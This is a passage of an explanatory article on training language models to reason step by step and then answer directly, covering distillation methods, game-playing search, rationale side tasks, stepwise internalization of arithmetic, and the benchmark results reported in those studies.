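# Training models to reason step by step and then answer directly: what is kept, what is lost, and whether the reasoning was faithful

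## What does it mean to train a model to reason and then let it answer directly?

Developers train many language models to write out their reasoning before answering, because this makes answers to hard questions more accurate. They can then run the same model without the written reasoning, so that it goes straight from question to answer, or from situation to action. People often describe this change, in terms borrowed from psychology, as slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking becoming fast, automatic "System 1" response. How much skill the model keeps is an open question, as is whether the written reasoning had much effect on its answers in the first place.

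A household chore makes a simple example. *ALFWorld* (2020) introduced a text simulation of housework, in which a program reads a description of a room and replies with one command at a time. To put a clean cloth in a bathtub, for instance, the player takes a cloth from the countertop, washes it at the sink and carries it to the bath. Suppose the chore is "put a clean mug on the shelf", and the agent (a model that acts over many steps) has just taken a mug out of a cabinet. With reasoning switched on, it might write:

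> Reasoning: I have a mug, but the task asks for a clean one and I have not washed it. I should go to the sink before the shelf.
> Action: go to sinkbasin 1

With reasoning switched off, the same model writes only:

> Action: go to sinkbasin 1

The text before the action is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In this example, the model takes the same action with or without the trace. But a model that relied on the trace to keep track of the washing might go straight to the shelf if it answered directly.

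### The basic terms

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. To produce one token, the model makes a forward pass, a single run through the layers of its network that ends in a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reasoning trace of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. Each pass can use all the text before it, including any intermediate results the model has written down.

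A policy is the rule a model learns for choosing its next answer or action in each situation. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on chosen examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Distillation is training one model, or one mode of a model, to reproduce the outputs of another. Usually a smaller "student" model learns to copy a large "teacher" model. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead used a single model as both teacher and student. The model first answered with intermediate reasoning, then learned to give the same answers without it.

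Some kinds of distillation need a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same tokens v, it is

D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it becomes large when q gives substantial probability to an outcome that p gives almost none. Say the teacher gives the sink 90% and the shelf 10%, while the student gives each 50%. The divergence is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms) with the student as q and about 0.37 with the teacher as q, so the order matters. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) used the student as q when they trained a model to do without part or all of its trace.

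### Two distributions over answers

In the think-then-answer format, the model takes an input x, samples a trace z from p(z|x), and then samples an answer or action y from p(y|x,z). In answer-only inference, it samples y from p(y|x), in a format that has no place for a trace.

A model rarely writes the same trace twice, so its overall chance of giving a particular answer after thinking is an average over all the traces it might have written:

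P_avg(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

For a language model, this average need not equal p(y|x), because the terms do not all come from one joint distribution, as they would in a probability textbook. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average its own symbol and states that it differs from the model's non-thinking probability. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) also uses separate symbols for the two.

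A model can answer differently in the two formats because the probabilities it assigns to an answer depend on the text before it. In think-then-answer, that text is the question, a marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning trace, and a marker that opens the answer. In the direct format, the answer immediately follows the question. The laws of probability don't require the model's predictions in the two formats to agree. The same weights produce both predictions, which connects them but doesn't guarantee agreement.

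A model asked for 17 × 24 might reach 408 in 95 out of 100 runs when it reasons step by step, yet give 408 a probability of only 0.2 when it has to answer immediately. Distilling reasoning into direct answers means training the model to narrow this gap, by pushing the probability of a direct answer, p(y|x), towards the average probability of the same answer after reasoning, P_avg(y|x). This may not always succeed, since a direct answer leaves far fewer forward passes for computing the result.

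A model that gives a wrong direct answer may still be close to the right one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states, the numbers inside the network partway through its computation. The method copies a state from the model's reasoning into a direct run on the same question, which sometimes makes the direct run answer correctly. The paper finds that for most questions, some direction of change in the direct run's hidden state leads to the right answer. This doesn't show how to do without the reasoning trace, because the experimenters sorted the states by whether the resulting answer was correct, and averaging the directions over a whole task worked less well. Still, the result suggests that the direct run often needs a better starting point more than it needs hundreds of extra tokens.

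### Four pairings of training and use

Traces can be present or absent in the fine-tuning examples, and present or absent again when the model runs. That makes four combinations.

| Fine-tuning examples | In use | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| With traces | With traces | An ordinary reasoning model |
| With traces | No traces | A model that learned from worked reasoning and now answers at once |
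| No traces | With traces | A model that reasons only because the prompt tells it to think step by step |
| No traces | No traces | A model that learned from questions and answers alone |

Comparing the two rows with no traces in use shows what traces contribute as training material. If a model trained on worked reasoning answers no better than one trained on answers alone, it learned nothing from the traces that it can use when answering directly. The "no traces" label is a little idealised because, as Yu and colleagues note, the human writing in a model's original training data already contains plenty of reasoning steps.

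Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to running this comparison in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 maths examples each. One copy was trained only on long reasoning, one only on short solutions, and one on a mixture, with a switch between the two. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the short-solution model scored 53%. The mixed model scored 77% with its reasoning switched off, not far below the 87% scored by the model that always reasoned.

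With its reasoning "off", the mixed model had mostly moved its reasoning to another part of the reply. It still averaged 2,971 tokens per problem, and its replies contained words such as "wait" and "hmm" more than 64,000 times over the whole evaluation. So that 24-point gain can't be credited simply to reasoning that the model had seen in training and no longer wrote. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the mixed model's no-think replies were short, averaging 854 tokens with almost no such words. It scored 5% there, against 2% for the short-solution model and 33% for the one that always reasoned.

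### Why "no-think" is not the same as answer-only

Many current models have a no-think mode, a setting that leaves the separate reasoning block empty. It places no limit on what the model writes in the visible reply. Wang and colleagues had another model judge the no-think replies of three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three benchmarks. The judge found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of them. In one geometry problem, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty, went through numbered steps in the reply, stopped to write that a result was not correct, and still finished with the wrong number. (The prompt did ask it to reason step by step, so some of this leakage was by invitation.)

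The same caution applies to milder cases. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Kalwar and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 86% in no-think mode, with an average of about 260 tokens, and 94% when thinking, with about 2,300. Each answer is a number, which takes only a handful of tokens, so a 260-token reply has room for a paragraph or two of working. The 86% is therefore better read as a score for brief reasoning than for no reasoning.

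Getting a model to output only an answer usually takes some enforcement. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with household agents by starting the reply with the tag that opens an action, so the model has to continue with the action. In the mug example, the reply would already begin with "Action:", and the model would fill in only the command.

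This works well for commands, multiple-choice letters and numbers. It works less well for open-ended replies, where the line between the working and the answer is unclear. Even the direct-answer baseline of Yu and colleagues averaged 165 tokens on a set of trivia questions. When someone reports that a model kept its performance without reasoning, the first thing to check is the length of its output.

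### Where System 1 and System 2 come from

In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman argued that people have two systems of reasoning, one that works by association and one that follows rules. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) argued in a reply, *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, that this distinction was too loose, and asked for explicit models of each process.

Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the labels System 1 and System 2. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book, he credits them to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. He writes that System 1 "operates automatically and quickly, with little or no effort", while System 2 gives attention to mental work that demands it, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Practice can make an effortful skill automatic, which is why a chess master can see a strong move at a glance. Kahneman also warns that the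 two systems are "fictitious characters" and that neither corresponds to a particular part of the brain.

Psychologists use the word automaticity for behaviour that practice has made nearly effortless. A person driving to work for the first time has to plan the route and attend to each turn, but after many repetitions the drive takes little conscious thought. Yu and colleagues base their approach to training on this idea and redefine Kahneman's terms for machines. System 1 produces a response directly, with no intermediate tokens. System 2 is any method that generates intermediate tokens first, including search and repeated prompting. These definitions depend only on whether intermediate tokens are generated, which anyone can check, and not on effort or awareness. Using this approach, they trained models to perform several tasks by answering directly, but it did not work for school maths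 problems.

The most important limit of the analogy is that both modes of a model run on the same weights, with no separate deliberate system. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B among the models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. Each token of a trace comes from the same kind of forward pass as a direct answer, so "System 2" in a language model is "System 1" run many times, with the results written down in between. Because the weights are shared, training on traces can change direct answers as a side effect.

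Kahneman's two systems also run at the same time. System 1 cannot be switched off, while System 2 monitors behaviour and sometimes overrules an impulse. A model in answer-only mode has no such second process monitoring it. Some recent work uses the labels more lightly. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to choose between answering directly and reasoning first, and calls dual-process theory a "conceptual lens".

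Kahneman writes in *Excerpts from Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Princeton Alumni Weekly, 2016) that System 2 often "endorses or rationalizes" what System 1 has already produced, and that people believe the explanations they make up. A model's written trace could likewise be a justification for an answer it had reached before it began writing.

### Why people drop the trace, and why others object

Dropping the reasoning makes a model faster and cheaper to run. Kalwar and colleagues point out that delay, memory use and energy all grow roughly in line with the length of the trace. In their GSM8K test, thinking raised accuracy by eight points but used nine times as many tokens. An agent uses the extra tokens at every step. In a run printed in *State-OPD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the agent needed ten turns just to find a mug and pick it up, and the format has a line for reasoning at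 every turn. For a robot, the delay is a further problem because its surroundings keep changing while it writes.

Losing eight points may be acceptable on school maths, but the loss can be much larger elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 63% to 24% in no-think mode, even though it still had about four thousand tokens of visible text to work in.

The other objection is that a trace leaves a record. If the household agent puts a dirty mug on the shelf, a developer with the trace can see whether it skipped the washing step or mistook the mug for a clean one, which the action alone doesn't show.

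The value of that record depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. Kalwar and colleagues are sceptical that it is faithful, and cite experiments that found no causal connection between a correct trace and a correct answer. But their own measurements show that writing out the reasoning helps the model reach its answers, even if a reader can't rely on the text to learn how. Before any further training, Qwen3-4B solved 92% of their graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two connected points may share a colour, when thinking and 29% in no-think mode.

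## How can a model learn the conclusions of slow deliberation without the steps?

The simplest method is to run a slow process, then train a fast policy to reach the same conclusion directly, using none of the intermediate steps in training. Game-playing programs were trained this way long before anyone tried it on language models, with a search through possible moves instead of a written trace.

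*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the game programs and the language models as cases of one process, internalization. Its strict formal definition requires a network with new weights to give, on every input, the same output that a slow procedure produced by calling the old network many times, and to do so in less time. Real systems only approximate this, so in practice it matters how close they come.

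### Search in board games

Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes a checkers program for the IBM 704 computer. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and gave every resulting board a quick score, a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces. It then worked backwards through the tree of moves, assuming each side would choose its best move, to get a look-ahead score for the current board.

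Samuel tried two ways of reusing these look-ahead scores. One was to store each board with its score. If a later three-move search ended on a stored board, that board's score already reflected three further moves, so the program in effect searched six moves ahead. With about 53,000 boards on tape, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a much better middle game would need at least twenty times as many boards.

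The other method also covered boards the program had never encountered. After each turn, the program compared its earlier quick score with the look-ahead score it had since computed, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Samuel pointed out that a perfect version of this would be equivalent to "always looking ahead to the end of the game".

A neural network can represent far more than a weighted sum of a few features. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used one to play Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. They called their training loop expert iteration. The "apprentice" is a network that takes a position as input and gives each move a probability. The "expert" is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from a position,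 spends more of them on promising moves, and plays the move it explored most. They compare the apprentice to System 1 and the expert to System 2.

In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert searches from each of them, and the apprentice trains on what the expert found. The new apprentice's probabilities then steer the search simulations towards likely moves. That makes the expert stronger, so the apprentice has better moves to learn from in the next round.

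The designer of such a loop has to decide how much of the expert's conclusion to keep. The obvious choice is the single move it picked. Anthony and colleagues also tried keeping the share of simulations that went to each move, by minimising

L = − Σ_a [ n(s,a) / n(s) ] · log π(a|s)

Here n(s,a) is the number of simulations that tried move a from position s, n(s) is the total, and π(a|s) is the apprentice's probability for that move. If the search divided its 10,000 simulations almost evenly between two moves, the apprentice is penalized only slightly for preferring the wrong one. Networks trained in the two ways had similar error rates when predicting the expert's move, 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on the shares played better by about 50 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

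With more training data, this apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, a roughly even result. (In an earlier experiment by another group, on Atari video games, the network still played much worse than the search it was trained on, even after 800,000 examples.) Anthony and colleagues then used the apprentice to guide the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds without using any lookahead.

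Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, developed the same loop independently and published it in 2017. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned without any human games. DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher". Its network takes a board position and produces a set of move probabilities p and a value v, which estimates who will win. Training minimises

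l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards z, the actual result of the game. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, the probabilities from the search. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. As in Hex, the search normally finds much stronger moves than the network proposes, so the network can keep learning from it.

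### How much skill the network holds alone

Silver and colleagues also entered the raw network in a tournament, where it played the move it gave the highest probability, without search. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. But the full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. At a gap of more than 2,000 points, the raw network would almost never beat it.

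AlphaGo Zero used its network to guide a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took roughly 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the network scores each legal option and takes the highest, without working through any replies.

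The chess network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs on the site, it was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for its teacher, Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the network's lower rating against programs: programs don't resign lost games as people do, the two groups of players seldom meet, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. On 10,000 puzzles that required a full sequence of correct moves, the network solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the network's score.

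The table compares networks playing alone with programs that search. The chess ratings come from one tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran and can't be compared with the Go ratings. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same design.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
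| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its teacher Stockfish (chess) | 2,299 | 2,711 |

In each chess row, search adds 400 to 500 points. Some of the gap in the last row comes from the network's design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) adapted a transformer more closely to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this kind outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation. One of these networks found a famous king walk by grandmaster Nigel Short, the sort of long plan that might seem to need lookahead. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether greater scale alone would have closed the gap to Stockfish.

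Ruoss and colleagues' chess network could fail to win games in which it was far ahead. The training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so several moves could look equally good. The network also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it might begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually end up with a draw. To prevent this, the researchers had the program consult Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so its rated games weren't completely free of search. The win probabilities the network learned left out which plan the player was following, which the steps of the search had contained.

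### Distilling deliberation in a language model

Yu and colleagues, who introduced System 2 distillation, applied the same method to Llama-2-70B-chat, an open language model from Meta.

1. Collect questions or other inputs, without correct answers.
2. Have the model work on each input with a slow method that writes intermediate text, usually several times over.
3. Keep only answers that pass a consistency check.
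4. Throw away the intermediate text.
5. Fine-tune the same model on the remaining pairs of input and answer.

Each training example must pass one of two kinds of check. For questions with one short answer, the model answers repeatedly and the majority answer becomes the training target. If no answer wins a majority, the question is dropped. The other check changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For instance, when the model judges which of two replies is better, it judges them again in the opposite order, and the example is kept only if the same reply wins both times.

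Once the reasoning traces are discarded, the remaining answers are samples from P_avg(y|x), the distribution of answers averaged over traces. The majority vote estimates the most probable answer, y\*. Fine-tuning then minimises −log p(y\*|x), which makes the model more likely to give y\* directly.

The slow method varied with the task. One task was to join the last letter of each word in a list, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". Another described people who did or didn't flip a coin, and asked whether the coin was still heads up. For both, the model rewrote the question in more detail and then answered the rewritten version. A third task used trivia questions with a misleading hint from the user. In one, the user asked who Christopher Robin's father was and added "I think the answer is Roald Dahl". For these questions, the model rewrote the question without the user's opinion and then answered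 it.

The fourth task was to judge pairs of chatbot replies from OASST2, a collection of conversations with human ratings. The model listed criteria, scored the replies on each one and combined the scores into a verdict. For the school maths problems in GSM8K, it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Direct answer | With deliberation | Distilled, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
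| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreement with human judges (OASST2) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the first four tasks, the distilled model kept nearly all of the benefit of deliberation or exceeded it. Token use fell most for the judge, from an average of 2,118 tokens per verdict to four. The order of the two replies also affected its verdicts less. Swapping them changed the verdict in 57% of cases for the direct judge before distillation, 30% for the slow method, and 12% for the distilled judge, though this consistency is close to what the consistency check had selected for.

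Some of these results come from small tests. The last-letter task had 200 test questions, built from the same list of 1,200 words as the 200 training questions, and the model learned it in three weight updates. The biased trivia set had 350 questions. To check whether the training did any harm, Yu and colleagues added 50 questions without a hint. The distilled model scored 78.6% on them and the original scored 73.8%, a difference of two or three questions.

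The OASST2 test had 273 examples, so the 58.4% has a standard error of about three points, and the examples came from the same collection as the training data. The judge also improved on MT-bench, a separate set of questions in eight subject areas, where its agreement with human experts was 28.1% when it answered directly, 64.5% with the slow method and 72.4% after distillation. This result is better evidence of a skill that carries over to new material than the near-perfect score on last letters.

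### How a student can beat its teacher

A model trained on the output of a process with 44.5% accuracy can reach 98%, largely because a majority vote over many attempts can be much more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose the slow method answers a question correctly 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over various wrong answers. As a teacher, it scores 60% on that question. But the majority answer will nearly always be right, and a student that learns to give it every time scores 100%.

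The vote can also do damage. If the most common answer is wrong, the student learns to be wrong consistently.

Even without the vote, training tends to cancel out scattered mistakes. Correct answers to the last-letter task all follow one rule, which is easier to learn than wrong answers that may have little in common. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on unfiltered answers still reached 87.5%. *Transcendence* (2024) studies the same effect in chess, with models trained to predict the moves of human players below a certain rating. The models could outplay everyone in their training data, but only when they sampled moves at low temperature, which strongly favours the most probable move. The paper proves that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the players, and that it can help even with a single teacher whose errors are random.

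Practice with the task accounts for another part of the gain. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered direct answers, without any deliberation, its accuracy on the last-letter task rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement on that task therefore did not come from deliberation. Three updates also seem very few for learning a new skill, so the model could probably already pick out last letters and mainly needed training to do so consistently.

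The coin-flip task is a better test of whether deliberation itself contributed. Training on the model's own direct answers left its score at 54.5%, slightly below where it started, while training on deliberated answers raised it to 75.7%. The original model's trouble with the wording explains some of this gain, since adding "Flip means reverse" to the question raised its direct score from 56.1% to 66.8%. Distillation seems to have taught the model how to read the question, which was the purpose of the rewriting step, and the distilled model no longer depended much on the exact prompt.

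Training the judge to reproduce more of the teacher's text didn't necessarily help either. Yu and colleagues trained one version to write out the merged evaluation, with its scores and explanations, and another to give only the verdict. On MT-bench, the verdict-only version agreed with human experts more often in seven of the eight subject areas.

### Why school maths failed

On GSM8K, the distilled model did no better than the original model. It scored 7.1%, while the original scored 7.6% when its prompt included eight example problems with answers but no working. Taking a majority vote over ten direct answers barely changed the result.

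Part of the problem was that only 56.8% of the 7,461 training answers were correct, even after a vote over ten attempts. But a student that had learned those answers well should still have scored near the teacher's 52.8%. The last-letter model succeeded despite a weak teacher, and the maths model was trained for far more updates (5,000).

A difference between the tasks probably matters more. A model can ignore a user's hint, or join last letters, in the same way on every question. But each maths problem needs its own series of calculations, and a final answer of 42 gives almost no indication of which ones. The student has to discover the method from the final answers alone, then carry it out in the few forward passes before its answer appears. Yu and colleagues say only that these problems require "a very different kind of reasoning" and leave the conditions for success to future work.

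A model can learn to do arithmetic without writing out the steps. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the small model T5-small learned to add eight-digit numbers step by step, then trained on the resulting answers without the steps. Its accuracy at adding directly rose from 0% to 94.7%. Addition follows the same procedure whatever the numbers are, so every example is evidence about that procedure, whereas solving a word problem about train tickets reveals little about how to solve one about paint.

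The amount of data may matter too. The chess network learned from about two million times as many examples as the maths model, and nobody has shown what would happen if a maths model were trained on a comparable number of answers. Tsilivis and colleagues note that gradually removing the written steps has worked well for multiplication, but results on more sophisticated reasoning are mixed, and some computations are harder than others for a model to learn to do without written steps.

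Training on conclusions alone also limits how the model can respond afterwards. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares students trained on a reasoning model's final answers, its full traces, or a mixture of the two. The students trained on final answers used far less computation. When a student trained only on full traces was told not to think, its replies still averaged 5,134 tokens. Only students trained on the mixture could answer both with and without a trace.

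## How can reasoning steps be used in training and then removed?

System 2 distillation probably failed on school maths because final answers contain so little information about the calculations behind them. The written steps contain that information, but it is difficult to train on them without producing a model that has to write them out every time. Some researchers teach the steps as a separate task that the finished model never performs. Others gradually delete the steps from the training examples, or train a copy of the model that isn't given the steps to imitate a copy that is.

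### Reasoning as a side task

Suppose Jesse's room is 11 feet by 15 feet and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. She needs another 149 square feet to cover the floor. A small model might need many questions like this to learn from the answers that area is length times width. A rationale, a short written justification of an answer, can include the rule.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, use this example to explain why rationales make good training material. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. They then trained much smaller models, from Google's T5 family, on two tasks. Each input began with a prefix, either "label" or "rationale", which determined whether the model had to produce the answer or the justification. Training minimised

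L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

Each term measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce, and λ sets the weight of the rationale term. After training, every input gets the "label" prefix, so the model answers directly, without first writing a rationale.

On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a T5 model trained this way on 12.5% of the examples beat the same model trained on all the examples with answers but no rationales. The method needed 75% fewer examples on ANLI, which tests the same skill, but only 25% fewer on commonsense questions and 20% fewer on arithmetic word problems. A T5 model with 770 million parameters also beat PaLM on one benchmark using 80% of the data. That comparison favors the small model, since T5 had trained on the task and PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt.

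Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, separate the two tasks more completely. Their network has two heads, which are output layers that share the network beneath them. The training text consists of a question, a rationale and the correct answer, in that order. The classification head reads the hidden state at the last token of the question and picks an answer. It can't use the rationale, because each token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. The reasoning head learns to predict every next token in the whole sequence. The combined loss is

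L_total = β · L_cls + α · L_reason

where L_cls is the classification head's error, L_reason is the reasoning head's, and α and β are weights. Both errors adjust the shared network, so learning to predict rationales can change the hidden state that the classification head reads. In use, the reasoning head is ignored and the answer takes a single forward pass.

Xu and colleagues tested four models on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Compared with training the classification head alone, adding the reasoning head raised the average score by 0.65% to 5.47%. The models also handled 96 to 142 times as many questions per second as they did when writing out their reasoning. But written reasoning did not help on these tasks. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.7 when trained to write a rationale before answering, and 86.3 as a plain classifier.

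The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained the most overall, rising from 77.3 to 81.6. About a quarter of this gain remained when Xu and colleagues removed the rationales and had the second head predict only the question and the answer. The model's most striking improvement, from 72.2 to 89.2 on 500 questions about cause and effect, didn't depend on rationales, since it scored 91.4 without them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

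### What the side task teaches

Training on rationales that belonged to other questions substantially lowered the Llama-3.2-3B average, to 65.1. So the rationale has to fit the question, but this doesn't show that the model learns to follow the rationale's reasoning. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* by changing the position of the rationale and the order of its words. The results below are for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

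| Training text after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% |

A model trained to give the answer before the rationale can stop after the answer, so it doesn't have to generate the rationale at inference. This order was also the most accurate. In one example, the question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale was that bodybuilders usually have more strength. Scrambling the word order of every rationale lowered the answer-first model's accuracy by little more than a point. Training on a few key words worked as well as training on the full rationales.

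In this position, a rationale seems to work mostly as a list of relevant words, which might help the model connect "bodybuilder" with "strength" and "faster". That would also explain what happened when Xu and colleagues swapped rationales between questions, since the swapped rationales still made sense but were about the wrong things.

Both experiments deliberately used post-hoc rationales, written after the answer was known. Xu and colleagues gave their teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correct answer and asked for a short explanation that justified it without stating it. Wadhwa and colleagues also supplied the answer first. A student model can evidently benefit from an explanation that played no part in producing the answer.

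Training with reasoning as a side task has reached commercial use. *LARF* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that rates how well a web page matches a search query, on a six-level scale. During training, a reasoning head learns to write rationales that cover, for example, the page's quality, its source and whether it is out of date. In use, only the classification heads run. An 8-billion-parameter version chose the right level for 50.98% of about 16,000 test pairs, compared with 49.35% for a version that wrote a rationale before each rating and 48.95% for a classifier trained without the reasoning head. It took 0.97 seconds per pair, while the version that wrote rationales took 5.68.

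Tencent also ran a live trial of a 1.7-billion-parameter student against the company's existing system. The rate of highly satisfied users rose by 1.77% and the rate of dissatisfied users fell by 3.22%. Because the comparison was with the existing system, it can't show how much the rationales contributed.

A side task doesn't make the model carry out the steps when it answers. That may be fine for rating web pages, where a good overall impression helps a lot, but it's less promising for multiplication, where the model has to do the intermediate calculations somewhere.

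### Removing the steps one token at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that writes out its steps, then shorten the trace in the training examples until nothing is left of it. They call this stepwise internalization. In their example, 12 × 34, the trace adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. They write all numbers backwards, so 408 becomes "8 0 4", because the model can predict the digits more easily when the units come first.

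| Stage | Input | Trace the model must write | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

Stage 0 is ordinary training on a full trace. At stage 1, the model has to continue from the second digit of 48 without having written the first. By stage 3, it has to compute the 48 internally and add it to 360, with only the 360 written out. Each stage adds only a little internal computation to what the model has already learned to do.

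Write the trace as tokens z₁ to z_m, and let s(t) be the number of tokens removed by training step t. The loss is

L(t) = − log P( y, z from token 1 + min(s(t), m) to token m | x )

Here x is the question and y is the answer. Once s(t) reaches m, the trace is gone and the model trains on the answer alone. The number removed grows at a steady rate:

s(t) = ⌊ Δ · t / T ⌋

T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the data), and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. For multiplication, Deng and colleagues set Δ to 8. The trace for multiplying two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so removing it takes about 31 epochs.

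Each removal abruptly takes away a token that the model has always written. To make the change less abrupt, Deng and colleagues use removal smoothing, which occasionally removes extra tokens ahead of schedule. The number of extra tokens, o, is random, with probability proportional to exp(−λo). With λ = 4, no extra tokens are removed about 98% of the time, and the other 2% of the time the model gets some early training on the next stage. Deng and colleagues also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, at every removal, because it relies on statistics from recent training steps that go out of date when the loss changes.

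With seven-digit numbers, leaving out either the smoothing or the reset made accuracy fall to zero partway through training, and it never fully recovered. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also failed. Removing tokens from the end of the trace worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, which leaves the model only a few positions in which to compute those last steps. Even with the full method, one run on nine-digit numbers succeeded and another, which differed only in its random seed, failed.

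### How much of the benefit survives

The table compares this method with two other ways of training the same model. One trains it on full reasoning traces, which it also writes out when used, and the other trains it on answers alone.

| Model and task | With full trace | Stepwise internalization | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9-by-9-digit multiplication | 100% | 99% | 0% |
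| GPT-2 Small, school maths (GSM8K) | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium, school maths | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school maths | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | 68% | 51% | 38% |

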